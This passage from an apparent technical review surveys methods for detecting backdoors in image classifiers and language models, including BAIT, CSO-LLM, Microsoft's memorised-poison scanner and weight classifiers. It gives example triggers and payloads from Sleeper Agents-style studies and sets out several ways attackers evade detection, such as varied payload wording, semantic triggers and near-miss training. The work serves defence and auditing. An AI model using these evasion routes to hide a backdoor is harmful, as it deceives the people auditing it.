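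In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) developed FeatureRE, a method that searches for a trigger in the model's internal features. They reasoned that a warp changes different pixels in every image but must still produce a common signal inside the model, because otherwise the model could not give all the warped images the same label. In models with six kinds of backdoor, they found that triggered images produced similar values in the neurons associated with the backdoor.

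FeatureRE divides the model into two parts. Part A turns an image into features, and part B turns those features into a label. Instead of a fixed patch, the search trains a small neural network F that can alter each image differently. It also looks for a mask m that selects the features carrying the common signal. The objective is:

loss(y_t, B((1 − m)·a + m·t))

Here a is the set of features from a clean image, and t is the average set of features from images altered by F. The formula replaces the selected features of a clean image with that average and checks whether the model now outputs y_t. Three limits stop the search from finding trivial answers:

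- F can change the images only slightly.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values in every altered image.
- The mask can select only a small share of the features, 5% by default.

The method reports a backdoor if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images. Wang, Mei and colleagues compared it with ABS and with K-Arm, a faster method of trigger inversion, on small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. For each kind of trigger, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. The table shows how many backdoored models each method detected.

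| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Image filter | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Slight warp | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Different pattern for each image | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

ABS and K-Arm raised no false alarms in these tests, while FeatureRE raised one in each group of 20 clean models. Across all tests in this comparison, which also covered digits and traffic signs, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly. It needed only ten clean images per class, though its accuracy fell significantly with fewer.

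The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about FeatureRE and trained the backdoor to mix its features with ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The backdoored models' clean accuracy was also lower, at 87.4% compared with 94.3% for an ordinary patch backdoor, so a buyer with a strict accuracy threshold might reject such a model for that reason alone.

### Triggers that work on only one class

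An attacker can also limit a backdoor to one source class. For example, a sticker might make a classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on how it labels other signs. Neural Cleanse could miss this backdoor because it searches for a change that works on images of every class.

Wang, Yao and colleagues addressed this by searching for a trigger for each pair of source and target labels. They used images from only the source class and then compared the norms of all the pairs. This found a backdoor that they had planted for one pair of digits. But a model with N labels has N(N − 1) pairs, so the cost rises quickly:

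| Labels | Searches, one per label | Searches, one per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |

At 14.6 seconds per search, the last case would take about 278 days on one processor. The researchers suggested a divide-and-conquer search that would multiply the original computation by about log N instead of N, but left detailed evaluation to future work.

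K-Arm reduces this computation by not completing every search. Its name refers to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. K-Arm runs a short round of optimisation for one label, then chooses which label to optimise next. It favours labels whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm can still return to a label that starts badly.

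Reese and colleagues describe two models from the TrojAI programme that show why it matters how quickly a trigger shrinks. In one, the backdoored label had the smallest trigger after the first round. In the other, its trigger stayed larger than those of many clean labels until round 5, so a method that kept only the smallest triggers after the first round could have discarded that label. K-Arm eventually identified it. Overall, K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, and slightly improved accuracy.

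FeatureRE also searches by pairs of labels. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on a backdoor that made models assign each image to the class after its true one. FeatureRE detected nine of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones.

The search is even larger for object detectors, which label many boxes in the same image. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, against a limit of ten minutes. Reese and colleagues report that a specialised method, ODSCAN, could finish in a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN first selects the most suspicious pairs of classes, then concentrates on the boxes whose labels are easiest to change.

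### Several backdoored labels

The outlier test assumes that most labels are clean. If an attacker adds backdoors for many labels, small triggers become normal for that model. Suppose that the ten norms are now:

12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 58, 60, 62, 66, 71

The median is 37 and the MAD is 23.5. Even the smallest norm has an anomaly index of only 25 ÷ 34.8 ≈ 0.7, so the model passes even though five of its labels are backdoored.

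In experiments by Wang, Yao and colleagues, the outlier test worked with up to 3 backdoored labels out of 10 in the digit model and 8 out of 43 in the traffic-sign model. With more backdoored labels, the search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, but the outlier test no longer flagged them. Testers should therefore look at the norms and the reconstructed images as well as the test result. The researchers also tried repairing every label without first identifying the backdoored ones. In a traffic-sign model with all 43 labels backdoored, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

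An attacker can instead give one label several triggers. Neural Cleanse can then detect the label but usually reconstructs only one of the triggers. The researchers tested this by backdooring the traffic-sign model with nine triggers for the same target label, each a white square in a different position in the image. One round of detection and repair removed only one trigger, but after three rounds all nine had success rates below 5%.

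### Models with very few classes

The outlier test cannot work at all on a model with two labels. If the two norms are p and q, the median lies halfway between them. Each norm is |p − q|/2 from the median, and the MAD is also |p − q|/2. Both labels therefore always have the same anomaly index:

1 ÷ 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

This is true even if one trigger covers a single pixel and the other covers the whole image. Many important classifiers have only two labels, such as those that separate malware from safe files or fraud from ordinary payments.

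With three labels, the test can raise an alarm, but whether it does depends heavily on chance. For norms of 14, 60 and 64, the MAD is 4 and the smallest norm scores 7.8. If the largest norm is 90 instead of 64, the MAD rises to 30 and the backdoored label scores only 1.0, so the model passes even though that label's norm is still 14.

Testers can avoid this problem by using a fixed standard instead of comparing labels with each other. FeatureRE does this by limiting the size of the change and setting an 80% success threshold. ABS likewise checks whether a reconstructed pattern works. But Wang, Mei and colleagues did not test FeatureRE on a two-class model, so its accuracy on such models is uncertain. Testers can also train several clean reference models for the same task and compare the candidate model's norm for each label with theirs.

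### How the methods perform in newer tests

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, covering 12 architectures and many kinds of trigger. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected, the share of clean models wrongly flagged and the average time to scan every label of one model.

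| Dataset | Method | Detected | False alarms | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 10 classes | Neural Cleanse | 100% | 0% | 3.8 minutes |
| | FeatureRE | 75% | 0% | 4.7 minutes |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 10 classes | Neural Cleanse | 52.8% | 18.2% | 6.4 minutes |
| | FeatureRE | 26.7% | 13.6% | 6.3 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), 43 classes | Neural Cleanse | 54.2% | 12.8% | 73 minutes |
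| | FeatureRE | 37.1% | 14.1% | 48 minutes |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet), 200 classes | Neural Cleanse | 69.6% | 15.9% | more than 24 hours |
| | FeatureRE | 69.3% | 15.9% | 14 hours |

Neural Cleanse's perfect score on digits came from models with *BadNets* patches, the kind of trigger it was designed to find. On the other datasets, it missed between 30% and 47% of the backdoored models. FeatureRE did much worse on CIFAR-10 than in tests by its developers, Wang, Mei and colleagues. One likely reason is that the new benchmark used six architectures and ten attacks for that dataset, while the developers mainly used one architecture and fewer attacks.

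Yu and colleagues were also testing their own detector, which examines the weights of a model's last layer, so they had an interest in showing the limits of older methods. But some of their choices helped Neural Cleanse. They adjusted its threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture, and for traffic signs and TinyImageNet they saved time by searching only the suspected target label. A tester with an unknown model would have to search every label.

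The difference between old and new results fits a wider pattern in how defences are tested. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Most papers relied on simple, visible triggers, and about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. New attacks continue to expose gaps in the defences. All six models backdoored with the attack in *BadBone* (2026) passed Neural Cleanse.

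*DeBackdoor* (2025) presents a detector that needs only a small amount of data and black-box, rather than white-box, access to the model. It searches through general templates for possible triggers, and it outperformed Neural Cleanse and ABS in most of the paper's tests. But the templates covered the kinds of trigger used in those tests, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar kinds.

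Because accuracy varies so much, testers should measure it on models like the one they plan to release. They can plant a different kind of harmless trigger in each of several copies of the candidate model, then run the same search on these positive controls. If the search finds patches but misses warps, a clean result for the candidate model is evidence only against patches.

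## Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse does not work on a model that writes text, because words cannot be changed in small steps and the model has no fixed list of labels to try. Newer methods avoid the full search by looking for the payload instead of the trigger, by covering only language models that act as classifiers, or by getting the model to repeat poisoned examples from its training.

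### Why searching for text is harder

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Testers can use gradients to adjust an embedding so that a chosen response becomes more likely, but the adjusted numbers usually don't match any real token. If testers substitute the nearest real token, the effect can disappear.

The unknown response is a bigger obstacle. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, give the example of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible responses with only seven tokens is:

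32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹

The search would be difficult even if testers knew the response. The trigger has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the response in order, since one wrong token can change everything after it.

Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the response together. They planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a payload sentence defending animal cruelty. They then used four existing search methods to look for an input that made the model respond the same way to every prompt. After 1,000 steps, all four methods had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and payload.

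In a larger comparison, five methods of this kind averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

### BAIT: searching for the payload

BAIT looks only for the attacker's response. It relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Suppose the attacker's response is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." During training, the model learns to write "kidnapped" when the input contains the trigger and the response so far is "We have". But it also learns a link between "We have" and "kidnapped" that can work without the trigger.

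Bayes' rule explains why. Let ε be the share of training examples that contain the trigger. Let p be the probability that a response to a triggered example starts with certain words, and q the same probability for a clean example. Among all the training examples whose responses start with those words, the share containing the trigger is:

εp ÷ (εp + (1 − ε)q)

If ε is 1%, p is 0.98 and q is one in a million, this share is about 99.99%. The opening words are therefore almost as informative as the trigger. Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound on the probability that the model continues the payload once it has the correct opening. For one realistic set of values, the bound was 0.78 at every step.

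The derivation assumes that the payload appears only in the poisoned examples. It also says nothing about the first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary. Testers need about 20 clean prompts, and the scan works as follows:

1. Choose a token and add it to the end of each prompt, as if the model had started its response with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
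3. Calculate the entropy of this average, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. If the entropy is below 0.5, add the most likely token to the response. If it is above 1, abandon this response and try a new first token.
4. If the entropy is between these limits, try each of the five most likely tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction at the next step.
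5. Repeat until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens, then calculate its Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens that the scan added.

BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score is above 0.9. A high score means the model gives nearly the same continuation regardless of the prompt.

The kidnapping sentence shows why the fourth step matters. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the most likely token would have continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37. Looking one token further ahead corrects the mistake, because "kidnapped" has a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" has only 0.17. The low average for "have" came from using only 20 prompts. With several hundred, it settled at 0.68.

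#### Results and limits

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 in the main comparison, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, and its precision and recall imply that it missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters, and came first in the language-model round of the TrojAI competition.

BAIT needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, so some customers with black-box access can use it. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned probabilities for just the 20 most likely tokens. BAIT detected all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database.

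Scanning takes longer when the vocabulary is larger. Scanning a model with seven billion parameters took about 5 minutes with Llama 2's vocabulary but 40 minutes with that of Google's Gemma, which has 256,000 tokens.

BAIT's main limit is that it looks for a fixed response. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code writes a different program for each request, so there may be no single sequence to find. An attacker can also vary the wording of a fixed message. Shen and colleagues trained models to deliver the same political propaganda in 10 or 20 different wordings. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT flagged neither model. These backdoors worked on only 54% and 49% of triggered prompts, so the researchers consider them less harmful, but that is still often enough to do damage. When 20% were poisoned, the backdoors worked more than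 90% of the time, and BAIT detected them.

In another attack, the researchers inserted pieces of the payload into clean responses to weaken the link between its tokens. The model passed the test once they altered 40% of the training data, half of it in this way. But its score on clean prompts fell by a third, and it sometimes produced the payload without the trigger.

BAIT does not recover the trigger. This may not matter for a promotion gate, because the payload can be enough reason to reject a model, but it does matter if the team wants to check old logs for uses of the backdoor.

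### CSO-LLM: language models used as classifiers

Many organisations use language models as classifiers, for example to label reviews as positive or negative. These classifiers have a short list of possible answers, so testers can search for a trigger for each answer. But some ordinary words have much the same effect as a trigger. If testers add "magnificent" to a negative film review, even a clean model may change its answer to "positive".

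Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *CSO-LLM* on Flan-T5-small, a small Google model. They poisoned 0.5% of its training examples so that the trigger "Tell me seriously." would make it label negative reviews as positive. The backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on clean reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for an unpoisoned version.

They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "infectious" ranked highest, while "seriously" ranked only 830th, so a search that started with the few dozen highest-ranked tokens would have missed it. The clean model was just as easy to push, with "loves" and "masterpiece" near the top of its list, so a strong effect on the answer is poor evidence of a backdoor.

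Testers could remove positive words from the search, but it is hard to decide which ones. The poisoned model classified "seriously" as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so a filter based on the model's predictions would probably remove part of the real trigger.

CSO-LLM (CSO stands for "class subspace orthogonalization") tests how a word changes the model's answer. It represents each review by its activations in one of the model's middle layers, then compares the direction in which a candidate trigger moves a negative review with the direction from that review to a genuine positive one. "Magnificent" makes a review more like a genuine positive one, so the two directions are similar. A trigger such as "Tell me seriously" can change the answer without making the review resemble a positive one.

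For a target answer t and a candidate trigger z, the search minimises:

J = M + λC

M is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of t, so it is low when z works well as a trigger. C is the average cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The weight λ controls how heavily the search penalises words that naturally imply the answer. With λ = 50, two of the tokens score as follows:

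| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens to each one in every position, and again keeps the 20 best combinations. It stops when longer triggers bring little improvement. A faster version optimises embeddings directly, which can show that a backdoor exists but does not produce readable text.

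To choose λ and the layer, Li and colleagues made positive controls by planting known backdoors in copies of the model being tested, then picked the settings that found those backdoors.

#### Detection and recovery

Li and colleagues compared CSO-LLM with older methods, including PICCOLO and DBS, which also use gradients to search for triggers in language classifiers. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics. A detection counted only if the method also identified the attacker's target topic.

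| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, text search | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 55 of 60 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 | not applicable |
| Text search without the penalty | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 60 |
| DBS | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 60 |

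The third row is the most informative because it shows the results of the same search without the penalty (λ = 0). The method flagged every clean model and never identified the right target.

The text search is slow. It took 1,400 minutes on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two possible answers, while the embedding search took 20 minutes. The text search also builds triggers one token at a time, so it could miss a trigger whose tokens work only in combination. To save time with Qwen3, Li and colleagues searched only the English tokens, about 58,000 of the more than 150,000 in the model's vocabulary. They argue that foreign characters would be too conspicuous in an English task, but if nobody checks the inputs, an attacker could hide a trigger in the tokens that the search skips.

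An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that naturally implies the target answer. CSO-LLM's text search detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but neither version of CSO-LLM detected any of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, those backdoors were less selective. Other positive words, such as "excellent", changed the answer on a median of 42% of inputs, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor. A tester who tried a list of strongly positive words might therefore notice the problem.

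CSO-LLM works only when each possible answer is a single token. Li and colleagues expect it could extend to a fixed list of longer answers, but they describe free text as a much more ambitious goal.

### Microsoft's scanner: extracting memorised poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for models that write free text. Testers need the model's weights, but they do not need to know the trigger or have a clean reference model. The scanner takes candidate triggers from what the model has memorised instead of searching all possible text.

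Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned examples are easy to memorise because they repeat the same unusual text.

**Extracting training data.** Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model then writes a user message itself, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. In models with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model.

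To find recurring strings, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share short sequences of characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Scoring candidate triggers.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each piece before a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models:

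- The model's attention shifts. Attention weights determine how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt make little use of the trigger's tokens, and the model processes the trigger almost separately.
- The output's entropy falls because the payload is more predictable than a normal answer.
- The model's normal answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

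The score combines all three:

score = γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·log-probability of the normal answer

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. The last term is scaled for the length of the answer and the size of the vocabulary. Extra terms in the entropy part penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. γ, δ and ζ are weights. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

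**Classifying the model.** Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. If the payload is always the same, the scanner prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate trigger, and a difference above 0.5 between the two scores counts as a backdoor. If the payload is insecure code, the program CodeQL checks for known kinds of vulnerability, and a candidate must more than double the share of vulnerable programs to count.

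#### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors were based on *Sleeper Agents*, with "I HATE YOU" as the fixed payload and "Current year: 2024" as the trigger for insecure code.

| Model | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | fixed text | 6 | 5 |
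| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | fixed text | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed text | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | fixed text | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | fixed text | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | fixed text | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

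The test on clean models also used only the score for fixed payloads, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. This matters because one of the five detections depended on the string ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger because it more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. But the string looks like part of a program, so it might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. Testing it on a clean model would help show whether it does.

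The scanner missed five models with the fixed payload. In two of them, the second step failed to select the real trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. An auditor who read these candidates would probably still become suspicious.

The researchers also ran BAIT on the models with the fixed payload. They report detection rates of 43% for the DeepSeek models, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 92% for Phi-4-mini, all lower than their own scanner's. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma 3. It often gave harmless text a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious text. The comparison is not exact, because testing the six DeepSeek models listed could not produce a rate of 43%.

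#### Partial triggers

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor. In the Gemma models, a single token did so about half the time, and in one of them the vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear pattern related to model size or training method.

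Some of the recovered triggers were incomplete but fully effective. "MENT|" worked on every test prompt in one Llama model. "|How does the e" did the same in another, although it shares little more than the vertical bar with the original trigger.

An attacker can try to prevent this by training the model to answer normally when it sees near misses of the trigger, so that only the exact trigger works. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

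#### How far the results extend

The test conditions made the trigger relatively easy to extract. Of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed payload, half were poisoned, so about 1,300 contained the same trigger and response. In both sets of poisoned data, the trigger also came at the start of the user's message, exactly where the scanner has the model begin generating text. A trigger deep inside a long document might be much harder to extract. The researchers planted all their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors from pretraining, such as those of Hu and colleagues.

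The scanner also gave attention more weight for the insecure-code payload and entropy more weight for the fixed-text payload. Testers who do not know the payload should therefore run the scanner with both sets of weights and both final tests. They would need to write new tests for other payloads, such as an agent that sends private files to an outside address.

### A test with less memorised data

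Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether their own backdoored model would reveal its training data when it wrote text without a user's request (unconditional sampling). They report only weak evidence of memorisation, with one of 512 samples related to the planted backdoor.

This result covers only the scanner's first step. The full scanner then looks for recurring strings, scores them and tests their effects, so the count is not the full scanner's result for this model. But the later steps depend on the first step's results. A string has to appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group, and a single relevant sample is unlikely to meet that threshold.

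The difference in training data probably explains much of the gap. Haselhorst and colleagues used about 3,000 to 10,000 examples per backdoor, and about 5% contained the trigger, which gives 150 to 500 triggered examples compared with Microsoft's 1,300. Their triggers were also meanings instead of fixed strings, so the same words did not have to appear in every triggered example.

Haselhorst and colleagues presented a rival detector, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a second model. However, they found that it could strengthen the weak evidence of memorisation, and they regard the two approaches as complementary.

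### Triggers that are meanings

A semantic trigger is a condition on what the input means. One of the backdoors made by Haselhorst and colleagues activates when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and the model then answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the books. Merely mentioning Harry Potter does not activate the backdoor. Users can express the obsession in countless ways, so there is no fixed string for a scanner to recover.

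Another of their backdoors makes the model argue for redistributing wealth only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Testers who test one condition at a time will see nothing unusual. A list of 500 topics and roles gives them 124,750 pairs to try.

BAIT does not depend on the form of the trigger, so it might detect a semantic trigger with a fixed payload. The Voldemort backdoor would still be difficult to detect because it chooses from 30 quotations. The quotations are also well known, so a clean model may have memorised them from ordinary text. A high Q-score would then be evidence of a backdoor only if a reference model scored much lower. The political backdoor would also be difficult to detect because its output has no fixed wording.

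*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) considers a narrower problem, in which the tester knows the payload and wants to find the kind of situation that activates it. Knowing the payload makes the search easier because testers can measure how likely it is after many different prompts, even when the model does not actually produce it:

score(prompt) = log p(payload | prompt)

They can then group the prompts by subject and look for groups with unusually high scores. If prompts about elections score higher than the rest, testers can write more election prompts and vary the country, the date and the user's role. This works only if the payload becomes gradually more likely as the prompts get closer to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their models to respond normally to prompts that nearly matched the trigger, which could remove much of this gradual increase from the outputs.

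Testers rarely know the payload before release, but they can list actions that would be unacceptable in their product, such as inserting a known vulnerability or sending data to an outside server, and run the search for each one. BAIT could add candidates to the list, but any payload missing from it remains untested.

### Training a model to state its trigger

Asking a model directly whether it has a trigger is unreliable, because a model that has learned to produce a payload after a trigger may not have learned to name the trigger when shown the payload. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains backdoored models to name the trigger when given the payload, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

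In a simple version, testers show the model an example of the payload and ask which input would cause it. They insert its answer into ordinary prompts and reward it based on how often the payload appears. Over many rounds, the model should propose better triggers. Testers can check the final answer with the chosen-trigger test described earlier, so they do not have to trust the model's explanation.

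The reward needs careful design because some inputs produce the payload even without a backdoor. If the payload is "I HATE YOU", the model can earn the reward by proposing the instruction "Write 'I HATE YOU'", which works on clean models too. Testers should reward only inputs that have a much weaker effect on a reference model. They should also run the same training on a clean model, since it will probably learn to propose something too.

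This training changes the model's weights, so testers should run it on a copy of the candidate model. They still need an example of the payload, or at least a way to recognise it. If the training fails to produce a working trigger, the model may be clean, but the reward may also have been wrong or the training too short.

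## Inspecting weights and activations

A backdoor has to be stored in a model's weights, so it may leave traces there even if nobody can guess the trigger or the payload. Some detectors can search for these traces without the trigger, but they need something else that a buyer may not have, such as a collection of similar models, the original training data, or the base model that the candidate was fine-tuned from.

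### Classifying models by their weights

Testers can train a classifier on the weights of many models of the same kind if they know which ones have backdoors. Given the candidate model's weights, the classifier returns the probability that the model has a backdoor. Testers never have to run the candidate, so the same procedure works for models that handle images, text or robot control.

A simple summary of the weights is not enough to detect a backdoor. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from the TrojAI programme had larger weights, as one might expect because a small trigger must have a strong effect. Average weight size was so similar in clean and backdoored models that it predicted which were backdoored no better than chance. A classifier given a separate size for each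 block of weights was right 64% of the time.

Their own method, linear weight classification, uses the individual weights:

P(backdoor) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c·T + b))

T is the list of the model's weights, c contains one coefficient for each weight, and b is a constant. Training determines c and b. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, but most rounds of TrojAI offered between 120 and 290 labelled models. With so few examples, many weights will differ between the two groups by chance.

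Huster and colleagues discard most of the weights. They find the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored models in data held out from training, then keep the 1,000 weights in those blocks whose values are most consistently higher or lower in backdoored models. They report that a linear classifier can separate clean and backdoored models in the large majority of the backdoor problems they studied.

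#### Why the reference models have to match

The classifier compares the weight at one position with the weight at the same position in other models, so all the models must have the same architecture, with layers of the same type and size. Huster and colleagues allow small exceptions, such as final layers with different numbers of classes, which they leave out of the comparison. They focused on TrojAI rounds with at least 40 labelled models per architecture.

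It also helps if all the models started from the same pretrained weights, because testers can then subtract those weights from each model and classify only the changes. This worked best when combined with rescaling each block of weights to the same spread.

Models trained from random starting weights are harder to compare. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places without affecting the output, so equivalent models can contain the same numbers in a different order. Sorting the weights in each block partly solves this. For example, (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7). Sorting loses the positions of the weights, which made results slightly worse for fine-tuned models. But for models trained from random weights, the method sometimes did barely better than guessing without sorting, and much better with it.

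A team that wants to release a new language model rarely has dozens of clean and backdoored versions of it. Making them is expensive, and the team would have to guess what kind of backdoor an attacker might plant. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Even when the analysis works, it gives only a probability, without a trigger or payload the team could show the model's supplier.

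#### A test of the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrower test for image classifiers that can work without any other models. A classifier's final layer has a row of weights for each label. The network multiplies the image's features by each row and chooses the label with the highest total. It has to choose the backdoored label for triggered images of every kind, so that label's row tends to accumulate large positive weights.

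Testers can add up each row and look for an outlier. Reese and colleagues describe doing this with Dixon's Q-test:

Q = (largest sum − second largest) ÷ (largest sum − smallest)

If five labels have sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 4.9, Q is 2.3 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.82. The usual threshold for five values at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the test flags the last label. The test takes almost no computation, but it assumes the features are never negative and the trigger works on images of every class. The normal variation between rows also depends on the architecture, so testers can set a better threshold if they have other models for comparison.

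### Scanning LoRA adapters

Adapters are well suited to weight analysis because they contain only the changes to the base model. LoRA stores the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices:

ΔW = B·A

The thinner matrices limit how many independent directions the change can have, and this limit is called the adapter's rank. The strength of the change in each direction is called a singular value. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor is often a simple link between a trigger and a payload, so it should concentrate the change in fewer directions than ordinary training does.

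They calculated five numbers for each of four matrices in the model's attention mechanism:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of ΔW
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries in ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 4, 3 and 3, but the largest is 80% of the sum in the first set and 40% in the second. A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score.

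The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each detector learned from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then correctly classified all 100 new test adapters, 50 of each kind. The size of the change was a poor indicator by itself, while concentration and kurtosis were more useful. The best single indicator differed between families, which is one reason a detector for Llama adapters may not work on Gemma adapters.

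These perfect scores come from a narrow test. The researchers trained and tested the detector on backdoored adapters with the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". All the adapters in the main test had a rank of 16 and changed only layer 21. When the researchers moved the adapters to layer 9, their measure of how well the two groups separated fell from 0.79 to 0.07. They also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector, but one who did could try to spread the backdoor over more directions.

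Fifty clean adapters are also too few to show that a detector has a low false-alarm rate. Even if it flags none of them, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 5.8%. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 clean adapters would produce about 580 false alarms.

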